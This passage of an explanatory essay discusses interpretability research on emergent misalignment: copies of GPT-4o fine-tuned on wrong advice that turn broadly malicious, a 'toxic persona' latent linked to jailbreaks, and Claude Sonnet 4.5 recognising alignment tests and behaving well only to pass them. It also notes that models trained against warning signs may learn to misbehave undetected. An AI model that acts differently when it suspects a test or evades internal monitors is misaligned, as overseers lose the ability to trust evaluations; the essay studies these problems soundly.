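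The original training set contained 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated three sets of the same size in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. One set had correct answers, one had obviously wrong answers and one had subtly wrong answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

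Every training set with wrong answers produced misalignment, and none with correct answers did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy of the model, trained only on bad advice about cars, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The bad-advice sets all produced similar amounts of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

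The same thing happened when the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than 6,000 written answers. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contained a representation of it.

The generalization has limits. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also becoming slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

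To find out what the training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they call latents. They compared how active each latent was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 with the most notable increases. They then *steered* the model with each of these by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations in one layer. Ten latents stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned copies behave better.

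The strongest of the ten, number 10, is what Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to *jailbreaks* (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm. On their account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they make bad advice more likely, and the model then shows their other behaviour too.

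### A persona or a new name for the behaviour?

"The model is malicious because it has taken on a malicious persona" is an informative explanation because Wang and colleagues can measure the latent, number 10, without waiting for the model to misbehave. If the malice were our only evidence of the persona, the explanation would be as empty as the doctor's remark about opium. In training sets that mixed good and bad examples, the latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health set or 75% of the code set. The latent was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat, which scored 0% on the 44 questions but was more deceptive elsewhere. The explanation therefore passes both parts of the test for renaming, since we can detect the latent independently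 of the outcome and use it to predict something further.

The researchers chose these ten latents partly for their effect on misalignment, and with 2.1 million to choose from, some might have had that effect by chance. But number 10 and three of the sarcasm latents were also among the 100 most active when the researchers looked only at the training examples, not the 44 questions. That makes chance a much less likely explanation.

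In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found something similar in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the features have to do with characters, which we would miss if we described each feature only as "a direction that causes bad answers".

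The persona may program for the misbehaviour, in Jackson and Pettit's sense. Latent number 10 is a direction in the activations of GPT-4o, so it is a candidate for the property that produces the misbehaviour. The other models have different activations and can't contain that direction, but they seem to share the coarser property of having *some* strong feature that represents a malicious character. If nearly every way of having that property leads to malicious answers across many subjects, then the property programs for those answers. It would also explain why training on car advice and training on insecure code lead to similar misbehaviour.

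The feature doesn't ensure misbehaviour when it is weak, as the 5% result shows, so we would need to say how strong it has to be. Similarly, to explain why the flask cracked, we need to say that the water was boiling, because "hot" is too vague.

"Malicious persona" is also too coarse for some questions. Wang and colleagues found that steering with latent 10 produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did produce errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. None of the trained models behaved exactly like a model steered with a single latent. A single persona explains why the misbehaviour is broad, but we need the mixture of latents to explain which kind a given model shows. Wang and colleagues think this may require tracing the circuits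 that connect the latents to the model's answers.

Steering alone also can't show that a fine-tuned model relies on the direction in the way its name suggests. The strongest steering that leaves a model mostly coherent may push it into states that no input would produce, and the parasite features found by Sutter and colleagues show how a change in one quantity can come from moving another. Subtracting the direction from models that were already misaligned is better evidence, because the feature was active in those models before anyone intervened.

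### Models that recognise tests

Researchers collect behavioural evidence by testing a model, but they want to know what it will do when it isn't being tested. If the model can tell the difference, its answers may show only how it behaves in tests, and asking more test questions won't solve this problem.

Google DeepMind recounts that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with recognising tests, then subtracted it from the model's activations. This weakened the recognition without removing it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

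To see why extra tests don't help, suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. (Everything but the 8% is invented.) If it recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.4% of them. Ten thousand tests would measure that 0.4% very accurately, but if the model wrongly suspects a test in 5% of its ordinary conversations, it will misbehave in 7.6% of those, nineteen times as often.

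In terms of comparative information, the tests support only the claim that the model behaves well in circumstances like those tested, which include being asked questions that look like a test. Evaluators want a claim that also covers other circumstances, and asking more questions that look like tests can't support one. More realistic tests would help, but DeepMind's team expects making them to become very difficult in the long run.

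Steering widened the range here by giving evidence about what the model does when it is less likely to think it is being tested. But steering might itself have caused some of the 8%. Wang and colleagues made a well-behaved GPT-4o misaligned by adding a direction to its activations, so a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that the model already had that tendency. DeepMind's team regards this as a core difficulty. One check would be to push the activations equally far in unrelated directions. If that also produced 8%, the figure would be weak evidence about the effect of recognising tests.

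### How far a mechanism carries

Looking inside a model can support a claim about untested circumstances if we have reason to believe the same mechanism is at work there. In Haiku, for example, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign, such as tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic papers. In one of these lists, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959, and wrote 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. Someone who had only tested the model on sums would have had no reason to expect this.

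Mechanistic evidence can also help when an internal change comes before a visible one, as happened with the toxic persona latent when 5% of the training data was bad. A developer who saw that latent's activation rise would have a reason to inspect the training set before the model gave any malicious answers.

Mechanistic evidence helps much less if it comes from the same narrow set of inputs as the behaviour. For example, the components that researchers found in Chinchilla fitted one format of the task better than another. Similarly, if a model recognises tests, researchers who study its activations only during tests will learn only about the mechanism it uses in tests. The weights are the same everywhere, but different parts of them are active on different inputs. The claim that the same parts will be responsible next time is itself comparative and needs separate evidence.

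Finding a circuit that produces bad behaviour also doesn't show that removing it would stop the behaviour. Networks can *self-repair*, meaning that other components make up for a part that researchers have disabled. DeepMind's team cites self-repair as one reason it doubts that complete reverse-engineering is feasible.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a different limit. People mostly use language models within larger systems, which may let a model search the web, run programs or work with other models. An account of one model may not predict what the whole system does, any more than a study of one trader would predict how a market behaves.

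An internal warning sign can also become unreliable if developers train against it. Training a model until the sign disappears may remove the bad behaviour, or it may only teach the model to misbehave without triggering the sign. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought this limits how much pragmatic methods can achieve, and hoped that deeper understanding would be harder to evade.

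Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could produce it easily, and had questions that brought it out. They also compared two versions of a model that differed only by a short period of training. To find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, researchers would have to notice that some of 2.1 million latents had changed, work out what those latents represent, and think of a situation in which they would matter.
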